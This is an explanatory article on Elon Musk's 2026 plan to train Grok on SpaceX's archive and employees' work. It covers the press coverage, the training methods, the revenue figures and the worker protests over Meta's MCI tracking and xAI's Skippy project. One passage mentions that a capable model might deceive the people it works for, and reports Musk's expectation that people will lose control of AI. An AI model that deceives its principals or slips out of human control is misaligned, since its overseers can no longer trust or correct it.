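# Elon Musk's plan to train Grok on the work of SpaceX employees

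## What Musk told SpaceX employees

In August 2026, Elon Musk told employees of SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company he founded and runs, that it would train its AI model Grok on all of the company's information, including their work. Grok is a family of models that answer questions, write code and carry out tasks in other software. SpaceX acquired it in February 2026 by buying xAI, the AI company Musk started in 2023. Meta had begun collecting its employees' computer activity in April to train AI, but paused the effort in June. Musk gave an unusual reason for his plan. He said Grok would take on the beliefs of the people whose work it learned from, and he thought that would be good.

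Musk told employees at a company-wide meeting that SpaceX would train Grok on "the sum total of all SpaceX information". "So in a way, it will be trained on you," he said. Employees would "effectively be the parents of the AI", and it would inherit their "thoughts and ideas and beliefs", which he called "a good thing". SpaceX posted the half-hour recording on X on Tuesday 11 August. The Next Web's *Musk says SpaceX AI will out-earn rockets by September* has the fullest English quotations.

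Musk's remarks about training on "all SpaceX information" take up perhaps half a minute, late in the talk. 瓦砾村夫 (2026) translated the whole talk into Chinese in *马斯克最新SpaceX讲话全文*, and most of it is company history: the three Falcon 1 rockets that failed before one reached orbit, the first booster landings, the Dragon capsule, the Starlink satellites and the Starship rocket. Musk then turned to AI. He predicted that digital intelligence would probably exceed biological intelligence a trillion times over, and said it therefore mattered that people build an AI that cares about them. He said an AI that was in some sense SpaceX's child would be a very good one, because SpaceX had gathered some of the best people on Earth in ability, morals and kindness. The remarks about training follow directly from that claim. A little later he added that humans would eventually be unable to control AI because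 it would be too clever, but that the parents of a child genius can still teach the child good values.

Musk used the word "parents" in an argument about how to live with machines that nobody can control, and he meant it at least half seriously. He did not explain, however, how training a model on a company's files would give it the employees' values and beliefs.

Investors had heard about the plan a week earlier. On the earnings call of 4 August, which SpaceX (2026) published as an edited transcript, Musk said of the next major version, Grok 5, that "we will be incorporating the entire corpus of SpaceX data", which he described as everything the company had produced in a quarter of a century. He described the benefit as technical, saying the data would make Grok "by far the best engineer", and had taken the same line in a July post about engineering data. He did not mention beliefs or parents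 to the analysts. At the all-hands, he added the claim about values and told employees plainly that they were part of the data.

### What the coverage added

Much of what readers learned about the plan came from short news reports, several of which include details that Musk did not supply. The most important of these details is in Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026), which lists "staff communications" as part of the training data. That phrase is the newspaper's interpretation of "all SpaceX information". In 瓦砾村夫's text, Musk never mentions emails, chat messages, keystrokes or screen recordings.

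Read literally, "all SpaceX information" includes the company's chat logs, payroll files, medical notes and designs for spy satellites. Musk cannot have meant quite that. Earlier in the same talk, he had declined to say much about Starshield, the company's national-security satellite programme, saying it was top secret. But he stated no exception for secret or export-controlled material when he discussed Grok, so his listeners could not have known from his words what would be excluded.

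A Korean article, *머스크 "스페이스X·그록 성장 확신…모든 직원, AI의 부모 될 것* (박, 2026), reported that Musk also planned to train Grok on data collected through Starlink, the satellite internet service. That would be much more significant, since it might include customers' data as well as employees'. But the translated talk contains no such statement. 박 was relaying a Business Insider report of 12 August, and IT之家's *马斯克确认准备使用员工数据训练Grok AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, doesn't mention Starlink data either. The most likely explanation is that 박 or an editor inferred this from the word "all". Free Press Journal also relied on Business Insider, so these three accounts are not independent confirmations.

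The Next Web made a different inference, based on a product SpaceX launched the same day it posted the recording. The product, Grok Bot, is an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with many steps by operating software instead of only answering questions. Each Grok Bot has its own computer in the cloud and signs in to applications. The Next Web reasoned that a company building such a product needs recordings of people at work, and that its employees are the obvious source. IT之家 and Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, made the same connection. The reasoning is sensible, but it remains a guess about SpaceX's intentions, because Musk described Grok's source material only as information and data, and when he told investors about everything SpaceX "has ever produced", that sounds more like an archive than new recordings.

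Musk asked everyone at SpaceX to use the company's AI and to make it better. Free Press Journal paraphrased this as a request to test internal Grok tools and give feedback. It is hard to tell from one sentence whether he wanted feedback or simply expected the AI to improve as engineers used it. Either way, an engineer who asks Grok for help with a design provides data, including the question, the context and usually some sign of whether the answer was any good.

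The Fortune report *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* (Hong, 2026) presented the plan mainly as a way to build a more capable model from the knowledge of strong engineers. That fits the earnings call better than the all-hands, where Musk talked about morals and kindness alongside ability.

### What SpaceX left unsaid

Reporters noticed at once how little the announcement contained. Four practical matters were open:

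- **Which records.** SpaceX had not publicly detailed the categories of employee information it would use, Hong reported. Free Press Journal, citing Business Insider, named internal communications, software logs and employee metrics as things the company had neither included nor ruled out. An engine drawing and a private message to a colleague are both "SpaceX information", but few employees would feel the same about handing them to a model.
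- **How SpaceX would collect them.** Tech Brew noted that Musk did not explain this. Copying existing archives and installing software that watches people work are very different undertakings, and his words are compatible with either.
- **Whether employees could decline.** Both Tech Brew and The Next Web raised the point and neither found an answer. A right to refuse would also be awkward to apply to a 25-year archive, which must hold a great deal of work by people who have since left the company and were not at the meeting.
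- **What safeguards would apply.** Hong found no comprehensive explanation of how SpaceX would handle employees' data, and Free Press Journal found no privacy rules for it. Nobody outside the company could say whether SpaceX would strip out names, who inside would be able to read the collected material, or what would stop Grok from repeating it to a customer.

Musk also did not say at what stage of training the data would be used, which greatly affects what the model could learn from it.

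SpaceX did not respond to requests for comment from Fortune or The Next Web. Hong's report appeared on 14 August, three days after the recording. Neither it nor the articles in The Next Web, Tech Brew and Free Press Journal quoted a SpaceX employee on the plan, so that first week of coverage does not show what the workforce thought. SpaceX next had a major opportunity to disclose more when it reported its third-quarter results on 20 October. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) covered revenue, spending and a purchase of radio spectrum from those results, but did not mention employee data.

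### How Grok came to belong to a rocket company

xAI's engineers learned on 2 February 2026 that SpaceX would acquire their company. The news came in a memo from Musk, and engineers at the Palo Alto headquarters cheered, according to the Business Insider reporting excerpted in Briefly's *The pressure is ramping up at Elon Musk's AI startup*. Musk's stated purpose had nothing to do with training data. He wanted to build data centres in orbit, which he has described as the most cost-effective way to produce computing power for AI, as Fortune (2026) reported in March. By then xAI was in some disarray. Nine of its eleven founders other than Musk had left, and Musk wrote that the company was "not built right first time around" and that he was having it "rebuilt from the foundations up".

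Part of the trouble was that Grok was not good enough at writing code, and SpaceX's own engineers knew it. Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported in April that some of them had been slow to adopt Grok for technical work because rival tools worked better for them. Some xAI staff were writing code with Claude, a model made by xAI's rival Anthropic. The gamble was on Cursor, a startup whose coding software many professional programmers use. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company on about 15 August, days after posting the all-hands recording.

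In between, SpaceX sold shares to the public for the first time, on 12 June (Fortune, 2026), and reported net proceeds of $85.7 billion. Hong gives a lower figure of roughly $75 billion from 555.56 million shares, which may leave out additional shares sold through the banks. SpaceX told investors in the offering documents that the money would go towards growth, including more computing capacity for AI. The listing helps explain why the plan came out when it did. Musk told employees that he would now try to hold an all-hands meeting after each quarterly earnings call, because that was more or less the only time he was allowed to talk about such things.

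The AI unit has changed its name more than once, which makes the coverage confusing. It became SpaceXAI after the acquisition, and Musk used that name in the all-hands for the AI side of the business. The Next Web wrote that the whole company had taken that name, which seems to be a mistake, since SpaceX kept publishing results under its old name. By October the company's accounts listed the AI segment as "Super Intelligence". The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* calls the unit the SpaceX Super Intelligence group and reports that it had laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok's image and video tool.

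| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 February | Musk tells xAI staff that SpaceX will buy the company |
| March | Musk says he is having xAI rebuilt; nine of eleven other founders have gone |
| 22 April | Bloomberg reports the $60 billion bet on Cursor |
| 12 June | SpaceX lists on the stock market |
| July | SpaceX releases Grok 4.5 |
| 4 August | Musk tells investors that Grok 5 will take in all SpaceX data |
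| 11 August | SpaceX posts the all-hands recording and launches Grok Bot |
| About 15 August | SpaceX completes the Cursor purchase |
| 20 October | SpaceX reports third-quarter results, with the AI segment now named "Super Intelligence" |
| 25 November | IBTimes UK reports Musk's complaints about the AI unit's progress |
| End of December | Musk's own deadline for releasing Grok 5 |

Grok's standing among its rivals matters because a company in the lead has less need of unusual data. At the time of the all-hands, Grok trailed the models of OpenAI and Anthropic on several major benchmarks, The Next Web noted. Musk publicly promoted Grok 4.5 as "roughly comparable" to Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and much faster, according to The Information. But on the day the Cursor deal closed, he called in to a meeting of Cursor's staff and told them that the AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that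 he was not used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*, which rests on five anonymous insiders by Gizmodo's count. The frustration apparently lasted into the autumn, when Musk reportedly renamed the SpaceX AI engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026).

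The joke, if Musk made it, matched the accounts. At the all-hands he had forecast that AI revenue would overtake the rest of SpaceX's revenue in September: "Not probably, definitely." AI had brought in $2.56 billion in the second quarter, against $5.25 billion for everything else, so its revenue had to more than double. By Gerut's figures, AI brought in $7.56 billion in the third quarter and the rest of SpaceX $7.02 billion, of which $5.25 billion came from connectivity (mostly Starlink) and $1.77 billion from space. The results do not break out September, but AI was ahead over the whole quarter.

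This success came much more from SpaceX's data centres than from Grok. The AI segment includes Cursor, the social network X and the computing capacity that SpaceX leases to Anthropic and Google, two of Grok's competitors. In the second quarter, newly signed leases for computing capacity brought in $1.6 billion of the segment's $2.56 billion in revenue. Musk told analysts that he expected only about a tenth of the company's computing capacity to go to training Grok. The revenue forecast therefore doesn't show that Musk's promises about Grok also come true.

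### How a model could learn from work records

"Training Grok on SpaceX information" could mean several quite different procedures, all of which start from records of people's work, such as designs, code, test reports and messages.

A language model is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of setting them. A program feeds the model a huge collection of text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Suppose a test report reads "the engine shut down because the valve stuck". If the model gave "stuck" a probability of 2 per cent after "valve", its error on that word is the negative natural logarithm of 0.02, or about 3.9. At 50 per cent, the error would be about 0.7. The program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced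 the error, then moves to the next piece of text, and repeats this trillions of times. The model learns facts, such as what a valve is, along with turns of phrase and habits of reasoning, without anyone programming them in, because they all help it predict the text.

Even 25 years of one company's files would probably be a small part of such a collection, so they would have little influence on the model. This is one reason to train the model further on selected data after the main pretraining run. Musk calls this supplemental training. The model still learns to predict the next piece of text, but each document has more influence because the selected data is concentrated and comes late in training.

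Fine-tuning comes later still and uses far fewer examples, which developers choose to show the model how to behave. An example might pair a draft design with a senior engineer's comments, so that the model learns to write similar comments on other drafts. Labs normally employ people to produce much of this material. xAI had a team of hundreds of experts who taught Grok subjects from finance to science, and in June it put a Starlink engineer, Jack Garabedian, in charge of them, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). Unlike most of SpaceX's rocket engineers, those experts knew when they took the job that they would be teaching a model.

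In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task instead of copying text, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Work records can supply the tasks. For example, if an engineer fixed a fault in flight software, a developer can give the model the faulty version and run the engineer's own tests to see whether the model's repair works. Tech Brew described a growing business in capturing the tasks people do at work, so that labs can build simulated workplaces in which models learn by trial and error. Agents depend heavily on this kind of data because public text is full of finished documents but contains very little about the steps people took to produce them, such as which menus they opened and in what order.

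The training stages differ in how much a model can pick up from an employee. Learning to predict thousands of an engineer's messages at least exposes the model to that person's opinions and manner, while practising on a fault the engineer once fixed may teach it only to fix faults. Musk's talk of inheriting "thoughts and ideas and beliefs" fits the first kind of training much better, but the second is closer to what a company selling agents would want from its engineers.

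His larger claim is about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue aims and hold to values that people would endorse. Alignment is separate from ability, so a model could design a superb rocket engine and also deceive the people who asked for it. Researchers who worry about this usually want to shape a system's values and also keep some way to watch it, limit it or switch it off. At the all-hands, Musk said he expected those means of control to fail eventually, which would leave only the system's values to work on. Instilling values is a more demanding use of the company's archive than the one he gave on the earnings call a week before, which was to make Grok a better engineer.

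## Musk's reasons for using company work

Musk has said that SpaceX's records will give Grok good values and make it a better engineer. Journalists have added a commercial reason that he has not stated himself. They say that AI companies are running short of useful public text and that the makers of AI agents badly want records of people at work. Someone could accept any one of these reasons and reject the others. Which one SpaceX acts on also matters, because engine test data might well make Grok a better engineer but would do little to give it good values.

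### The argument from values

Written out as premises, the argument Musk made at the all-hands is roughly this:

1. AI will become far more intelligent than people, who will then be unable to control it.
2. From that point, people's safety depends on what the AI values, and an AI with bad aims would be extremely dangerous.
3. A model takes on the outlook of the people whose work it learns from.
4. SpaceX's employees are unusually good people, in morals as well as ability.
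5. Training Grok on their work therefore makes it safer.

For the plan to work, SpaceX's employees only have to be a better influence on Grok than whatever it would learn from otherwise, and that may not be difficult. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* that SpaceX's AI unit has trained Grok on posts from X and on the work of in-house specialists. The correspondence of people who are trying to land a rocket could well be a better influence than many of those posts.

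The fourth premise is easier to defend if it concerns working habits instead of general goodness. Dishonesty in rocket engineering has quick consequences, since an engineer who hides a cracked weld may lose the vehicle. A good engineering archive should therefore contain many examples of people reporting their own mistakes, changing their minds after a test and telling a manager that something isn't ready to fly. Most people would want a powerful AI to have those habits. But nobody outside SpaceX knows how much of its archive shows them, and 25 years of office correspondence must also contain examples of people flattering, shifting blame and cutting corners to meet deadlines. Musk did not propose a way to separate the good examples from the bad.

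The first premise makes the conclusion more attractive but also riskier. If people will lose control of AI, even a small improvement in its values could matter a great deal, but nobody could then correct a Grok that had learned the wrong values from the archive. Someone who expects to lose control should want strong evidence that the method works before relying on it. Musk offered no evidence for the third premise, though researchers have run experiments that bear on it.

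### From truth-seeking to parenthood

Musk has made similar arguments for some years. In April 2023 he told the television host Tucker Carlson that he wanted to build a "truth-seeking" AI. He reasoned that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because humans are an interesting part of it. In March 2024, at the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, he compared building advanced AI to raising an enormously intelligent child and said the upbringing mattered. He was largely concerned with honesty, and said developers should not force an AI to lie, even when the truth is unpleasant.

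SpaceX has since listed using solar energy to power truth-seeking AI among its purposes, along with satellite communications and cities on other planets. The list appears in the prospectus for its June share sale, as republished by ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site.

Musk's comparison of AI to a child changed between 2024 and 2026. In the 2024 version, the AI would turn out well because of how its developers treated it. At the 2026 all-hands, Musk emphasized who the parents were. He told employees that Grok's inheriting their beliefs was a benefit, which is in some tension with truth-seeking, since a truth-seeking AI should drop an engineer's belief as soon as the evidence goes against it.

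The two ideas are compatible if Grok inherits the habit of testing beliefs rather than the beliefs themselves. That habit would be reasonable to want from a company that destroys prototypes in tests to find their flaws. But Musk didn't say this, and employees' "thoughts and ideas and beliefs" would presumably include their politics and their opinions of him.

### Making Grok a better engineer

Musk gave the technical reason in a post on X on 21 July 2026, three weeks before the all-hands. He wrote that SpaceX's "massive corpus of world-class engineering data" would go into the supplemental training of the "2T run". He expected it to "dramatically improve Grok's engineering capabilities". Basenor's *Musk* (2026), an article on the website of a shop that sells Tesla accessories, quotes these phrases.

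In the post, Musk promised only engineering data and excluded anything covered by ITAR, the US rules that restrict sharing technical data on weapons and much space hardware with foreigners. By August he was promising investors and employees that Grok would learn from everything the company had. He may simply have been speaking more loosely to a friendly audience. But if he widened the plan deliberately, the reason he gave in July does not cover the change, because an interest in engineering ability explains why SpaceX would want design files and test results but does not explain well why it would want everything else.

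Reports disagree about what "2T" means. Basenor took it to mean that SpaceX would train the model on about two trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. IT之家's *马斯克：SpaceX的工程数据将被用于训练Grok大模型* (2026) took it to mean a model with about two trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as Grok 4.5 has.

IT之家 is very probably right that the two trillion figure refers to the model's parameters. It reported that Musk had earlier described a two-trillion-parameter model as in its last stage of training and due to finish that same week. Two trillion tokens would also be a strangely small amount of text to boast about in 2026, given that Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion in 2024. If so, the figure doesn't show how much text SpaceX would supply or how much influence that text would have.

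The timing is also odd, because if the model was days from finishing, SpaceX had little time to sort its archive, remove the restricted material and train on the rest, unless the supplemental stage was to come after the run that was ending. IT之家 noted that outsiders expected this model to be released as Grok 4.6, but two weeks later Musk told investors that the data would go into Grok 5. SpaceX may intend to use the records in both models, or it may have postponed using them until Grok 5.

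The best argument that the data would help is that SpaceX repeatedly tests its designs and revises them. Basenor described a tight loop in which the company designs a part, simulates it, builds it, flies it, recovers the data and designs it again. Suppose a simulation predicts that a bracket will survive launch, but the bracket cracks in a vibration test. The engineers trace the crack to a sharp corner and round it off, and the next bracket holds. Textbooks mostly leave out failures like this, but a model trained on the whole sequence would get the prediction, the result that contradicted it, the explanation and a check on the explanation.

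Basenor also argued that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can't match this because none of them owns a company that launches rockets. That seems a little too strong. Many other firms design, test and redesign hardware, and a rival could pay them for their engineering records. But SpaceX would not have to negotiate with anyone, and few other companies have flown and recovered so many of their own machines.

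The ITAR exclusion weakens Musk's case, perhaps considerably. Both Basenor and IT之家 expected that details of the Merlin and Raptor engines and rocket guidance would be excluded, leaving manufacturing methods, materials science and some of the Starlink hardware. They were guessing how SpaceX would apply the rules; Musk did not announce these limits. If they are right, Grok would learn less from the work SpaceX is most famous for than Musk's description suggests.

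SpaceX had already tried something similar with programmers. According to IT之家, Grok 4.5, released on 8 July, was trained partly on data from Cursor. The same article described the July plan as part of Musk's wider habit of pooling data across his companies, with Tesla contributing driving data and manufacturing experience and X contributing conversations. To judge whether Grok has become better at engineering, Basenor sensibly suggested in July that people watch for published results on engineering tasks and suspect that the improvement had failed if none appeared.

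### The shortage of training text

The Next Web attributed the plan to a shortage of training data, since AI companies have exhausted the readily available internet. This is roughly right, but "exhausted" slightly overstates it. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated that people had written around 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if the trends at the time continued.

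Company archives are too small to fill a gap of that size. According to Constantin, Spirit Airlines, a US budget carrier that collapsed, left behind 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages. If an average email has 200 tokens and an average chat message 20, which are only guesses, the total is 30 billion tokens. That is a five-hundredth of what Meta used for Llama 3, so a lab that only needed more text would need hundreds of such archives.

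The commercial case therefore has to depend on the kind of text a company holds. A Grok Bot paying a supplier's invoice might have to open the email, find the matching order in a different program, notice that the supplier has billed for 40 valves when the company ordered 30, and work out whom to ask. Software manuals on the public web explain how to use each program, but not what a sensible person would do about the ten extra valves. Emails between a buyer and an engineer might explain that.

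The messages and fault reports in SpaceX's archive probably contain plenty of such material. Unless the company has already been recording screens, it probably has much less of the detailed data on clicks and keystrokes that would teach an agent to use a computer. So the commercial argument, unlike the engineering one, gives SpaceX a motive to start collecting new data.

### Bidding for dead companies' emails

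Google offered $10 million for Spirit's records, and micro1 later bid $12.5 million. Both companies evidently thought an airline's ordinary correspondence could be useful to an AI developer, even though airlines aren't especially known for brilliant engineering or good morals.

SpaceX has also considered gathering company work for training more systematically. Constantin relayed a Bloomberg report of 17 September that people at the company had discussed buying customer and operational records from troubled or defunct startups to train its models. The company wanted the records because they were cheap. The talks were informal and might not lead to a purchase, and SpaceX did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. Constantin saw the talks as a change from Grok's earlier reliance on posts from X and in-house specialists, and noted that the AI unit had paused hiring for its specialist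 team in June.

The talks make it harder to believe that values are the main reason for using SpaceX's own records. The staff and customers of failed startups are unlikely moral examples for a superhuman machine. If SpaceX is willing to train Grok on their records too, it presumably wants operational records from wherever it can get them, and its own employees are the nearest source. Musk could reply that Grok would learn office work from the startups' records and how to behave from SpaceX's. But SpaceX would then need a way to stop Grok from learning behaviour from the startups' records as well.

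The prices suggest that buyers see these records as useful but not especially valuable. Google's $10 million bid was less than two cents per message. SpaceX spent $16.44 billion on equipment and buildings for AI in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026), so Google's bid would have covered about an hour and twenty minutes of that spending. Bankrupt companies can't bargain very hard, which may explain part of the low price. Still, records are so cheap compared with computing power that a lab could justify buying them for quite a small improvement in its model, and SpaceX doesn't have to buy the records of its own employees.

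### Whether the revenue forecast came true

The Next Web linked the training plan to Musk's forecast that AI would out-earn the rest of SpaceX in September. It argued that SpaceX needed the agents to reach that revenue target and needed data from its staff's work to build them. The third-quarter results can be used to test whether SpaceX needed the agents to reach the target.

The forecast held for the quarter as a whole. The second-quarter figures below are from Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026), and the third-quarter figures are from Gerut.

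| Revenue, $ billion | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.56 | 7.56 |
| Connectivity (mostly Starlink) | 4.29 | 5.25 |
| Space | 0.96 | 1.77 |
| Everything except AI | 5.25 | 7.02 |

AI revenue for the third quarter was about $0.54 billion higher than revenue from the rest of the company, even though the rest had grown by a third. SpaceX counted almost exactly that amount of advertising revenue as AI revenue, so without advertising the two were about level. But AI revenue had nearly tripled from the previous quarter, so its lead was probably larger in September than over the whole quarter. Musk also told employees that AI would "significantly exceed" the rest in the fourth quarter, but SpaceX has not yet reported those results.

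Grok played a small part in this growth. EconoTimes reported that SpaceX attributed the growth mainly to new cloud agreements, the Cursor purchase and wider use of Grok, without giving a separate figure for Grok. A single customer supplied 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the quarter. Bloomberg reported that this customer was Anthropic, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*. That comes to about $5.0 billion, or two thirds of all AI revenue, which leaves at most a third for Grok.

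Subtracting revenue from Anthropic and advertising leaves about $2.0 billion, which came from Grok, Cursor, and everyone else who rents computing power from SpaceX. One of those customers, the startup Reflection AI, agreed to pay $150 million a month from July, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal*. If Reflection paid in full for all three months, about $1.5 billion came from Google, Cursor and Grok combined. Grok's sales must have been lower than that, probably much lower.

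Some coverage has overstated the rental business. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, puts rentals to those two companies at more than half of SpaceX's income, but the whole AI segment, including adverts and Cursor, came to only 52 per cent. Still, without Anthropic, the AI segment would have earned about $2.5 billion, far less than the $7.0 billion earned by the rest of SpaceX.

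Musk's forecast was also less daring than it sounded, because SpaceX had already signed $6.7 billion of cloud deals for the second half of the year, as Fortune (2026) reported a week before the recording came out. He had some reason to publicize the deals, since the company's shares had dropped 14 per cent after its August results as investors worried about spending on AI, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026). *SpaceX’s AI segment now drives more than half its revenue* (Rogers, 2026) quotes a fund manager who credited the October results to computing contracts signed earlier in the year, which he said had turned into revenue faster than many people expected. His firm sells a fund that bets on SpaceX's shares, but the figures support his explanation.

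So SpaceX did not need Grok Bot or its employees' data to reach the target, but it may need them later. According to 杨 (2026), in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3*, Anthropic has committed to pay up to $120.5 billion by 2029, or roughly $3.1 billion a month from December, but can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would have to find another tenant or sell a product of its own that customers wanted as much. That risk is a better commercial reason to improve Grok than the September forecast was.

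In the meantime, Grok competes with those tenants for chips. Musk warned in November that renting out computing power might pay better than developing new AI, and told engineers they could be fired for wasting the chips, Udinmwen reported. Supplemental training on files that SpaceX already holds takes far less computing than a new pretraining run, so it is one of the few ways to improve Grok without giving up much rental income.

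## Why employees object to becoming training data

SpaceX employees may not want Grok to learn from their work, but the first reports on Musk's plan quoted none of them. The best guide to their possible objections is the written protests of workers at Meta and Musk's xAI, whose employers wanted to train AI on them.

### What Meta recorded

On 21 April 2026, an AI researcher at Meta announced in an internal channel that the company was installing software called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) on its US employees' computers. It captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and took occasional snapshots of the screen. Meta wanted the data to train AI agents because its models were bad at simple office tasks, such as choosing from a dropdown menu. The researcher wrote that all employees could help "simply by doing their daily work", according to the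 Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026).

Recordings like these pair what was on the screen with what the person did next. A model trained on enough pairs can learn to work out where to click on an unfamiliar expenses form.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had told staff the day before that he wanted agents to "primarily do the work" while people directed and reviewed them. He also wanted the agents to detect whenever a person stepped in and do better next time, which would make employees' corrections training data too.

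Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company would use the MCI data only to train models and not to assess anyone's performance. He said safeguards protected "sensitive content", but he didn't specify what the software would leave out.

Employees asked for details in an exchange that Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reported from screenshots. Some worried about their health and financial information because the software could monitor their Gmail use. Bosworth replied that "it may be best not to check personal email on your work computer". He told another employee that the project had completed "the usual kind" of privacy review. When someone asked about opting out, he wrote, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop."

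Meta did not install the MCI software in Europe, a decision Platformer attributed to European privacy law and worker protections. But Meta acknowledged that MCI could still capture emails and chats that staff abroad sent to American colleagues, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta’s AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026). Reuters reporters Paul and Sterling found that MCI drew on more than 200 apps and websites. According to RTÉ, these included the code-sharing site GitHub and the chat service Slack.

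### The petition

Two days after the announcement, Meta told staff it would cut about a tenth of its workforce, roughly 8,000 people. On 12 May, eight days before the cuts, employees put up flyers against MCI in at least five US offices, as Bansal reported in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (2026). On the flyers, they called it an "Employee Data Extraction Factory", and they left copies in meeting rooms, by vending machines and in toilets, according to The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026). They also used the flyers to ask people to sign an online petition. In London, meanwhile, some Meta workers began recruiting for a union.

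The petitioners wanted Meta to commit to never collecting this kind of data for AI training, whether from employees, contractors or interns. They argued that the software would inevitably pick up Social Security numbers and health information. They had reasons to doubt that Meta would keep this information safe, including a €91 million fine in 2024 for storing users' passwords in plain text. In their letter, copied in *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*, they wrote that Meta provided no completed privacy reviews when employees asked about them, which casts doubt on Bosworth's assurance about privacy. Meta may have completed a review and declined to share it, but staff would still have had only Bosworth's assurance to rely on.

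More than 1,600 people had signed the open letter by mid-June, about 2 per cent of the 78,865 people Meta employed before the layoffs. The share was higher among the people the software recorded, because it ran only on American computers. Signing an open letter against management also takes courage when the company is choosing whom to dismiss. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how many employees agreed.

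In June, Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta's AI division, told employees that they could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for a full exemption. He did not explain how Meta would decide who got one, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes*. The campaigners still demanded that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, scrap MCI "entirely, immediately, forever", as quoted in Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

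### The leak and the pause

The petitioners' fears about security soon proved right. Reuters had already reported in May that Meta was storing the recordings unencrypted. On 18 June it emerged that more people could open some of the data than Meta had intended, according to the timeline in Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026). eWeek's *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* reported that Meta's first fix failed. Four days later, an engineer warned in an internal security notice that anyone in the company could access databases of MCI data.

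The records included "private conversations" and "people & performance data", according to internal documents that Reuters describes in Allwork.Space's *Meta Pauses Employee Activity Tracking Program Over Data Security Concerns* (2026). One employee wrote that thousands of staff had opened personal tax or medical information on their work computers and that Meta had promised "aggressive filtering".

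Meta paused MCI the same day and told a reporter before it told its staff, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*. A spokesperson said Meta had "no indication at this time" that employees had improperly accessed the data, but the company was only beginning its investigation.

The same week, Meta backed down over moving employees into AI training roles. It had transferred roughly 6,500 people in May, a move employees called "the draft". One of them asked on an internal chat whether they could swap with someone about to lose their job, Bansal reported. Meta told them it would "defer to each individual's choice", according to The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026).

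In September, MCI was still on hold and the petition had passed 1,800 signatures. Meta described the programme as suspended rather than cancelled, and indicated that taking part would be optional if it returned. Token Runner found no further change by 28 October. Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the two months of recordings, and Token Runner found that published accounts contradicted each other on this, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the recording produced anything useful.

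### Project Skippy at xAI

A year before the MCI protests, xAI met similar resistance from its tutors, employees whose job was to teach Grok by producing and checking examples. In a project called Skippy, xAI asked them to record videos of their faces so that Grok could learn to interpret expressions and emotions.

xAI tutors talked in pairs for 15 to 30 minutes, with one playing a Grok user and the other a host. xAI wanted "imperfect data" because a model trained only on perfectly clear video would recognize a narrower range of expressions. It also suggested topics that would provoke a reaction, such as how the speaker secretly manipulated people. Business Insider found these details in internal documents and Slack messages, and Belanger summarized its reporting in *xAI workers balked over training request to help “give Grok a face”* (2025).

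xAI also asked the tutors to sign a licence to their recordings. The licence was "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, sub-licensable, royalty-free", according to the Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in *xAI used employee biometric data to train Elon Musk’s AI girlfriend*. In plain terms, xAI could use the material anywhere and for ever without paying, and could let other companies use it too.

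Dozens of employees raised concerns. Some feared that xAI would use their likenesses to say things they had never said. The company answered that it would use the videos "solely" for training, would not share them outside the company and would not create a digital version of anyone. But a lead engineer had told staff at an introductory meeting that xAI "might eventually use" the data to build avatars of people. The licence also gave xAI far more freedom than its assurances suggested, including the right to sub-license the videos. A company that planned to keep them in-house had no obvious need for that right, although lawyers often ask for broad rights out of habit.

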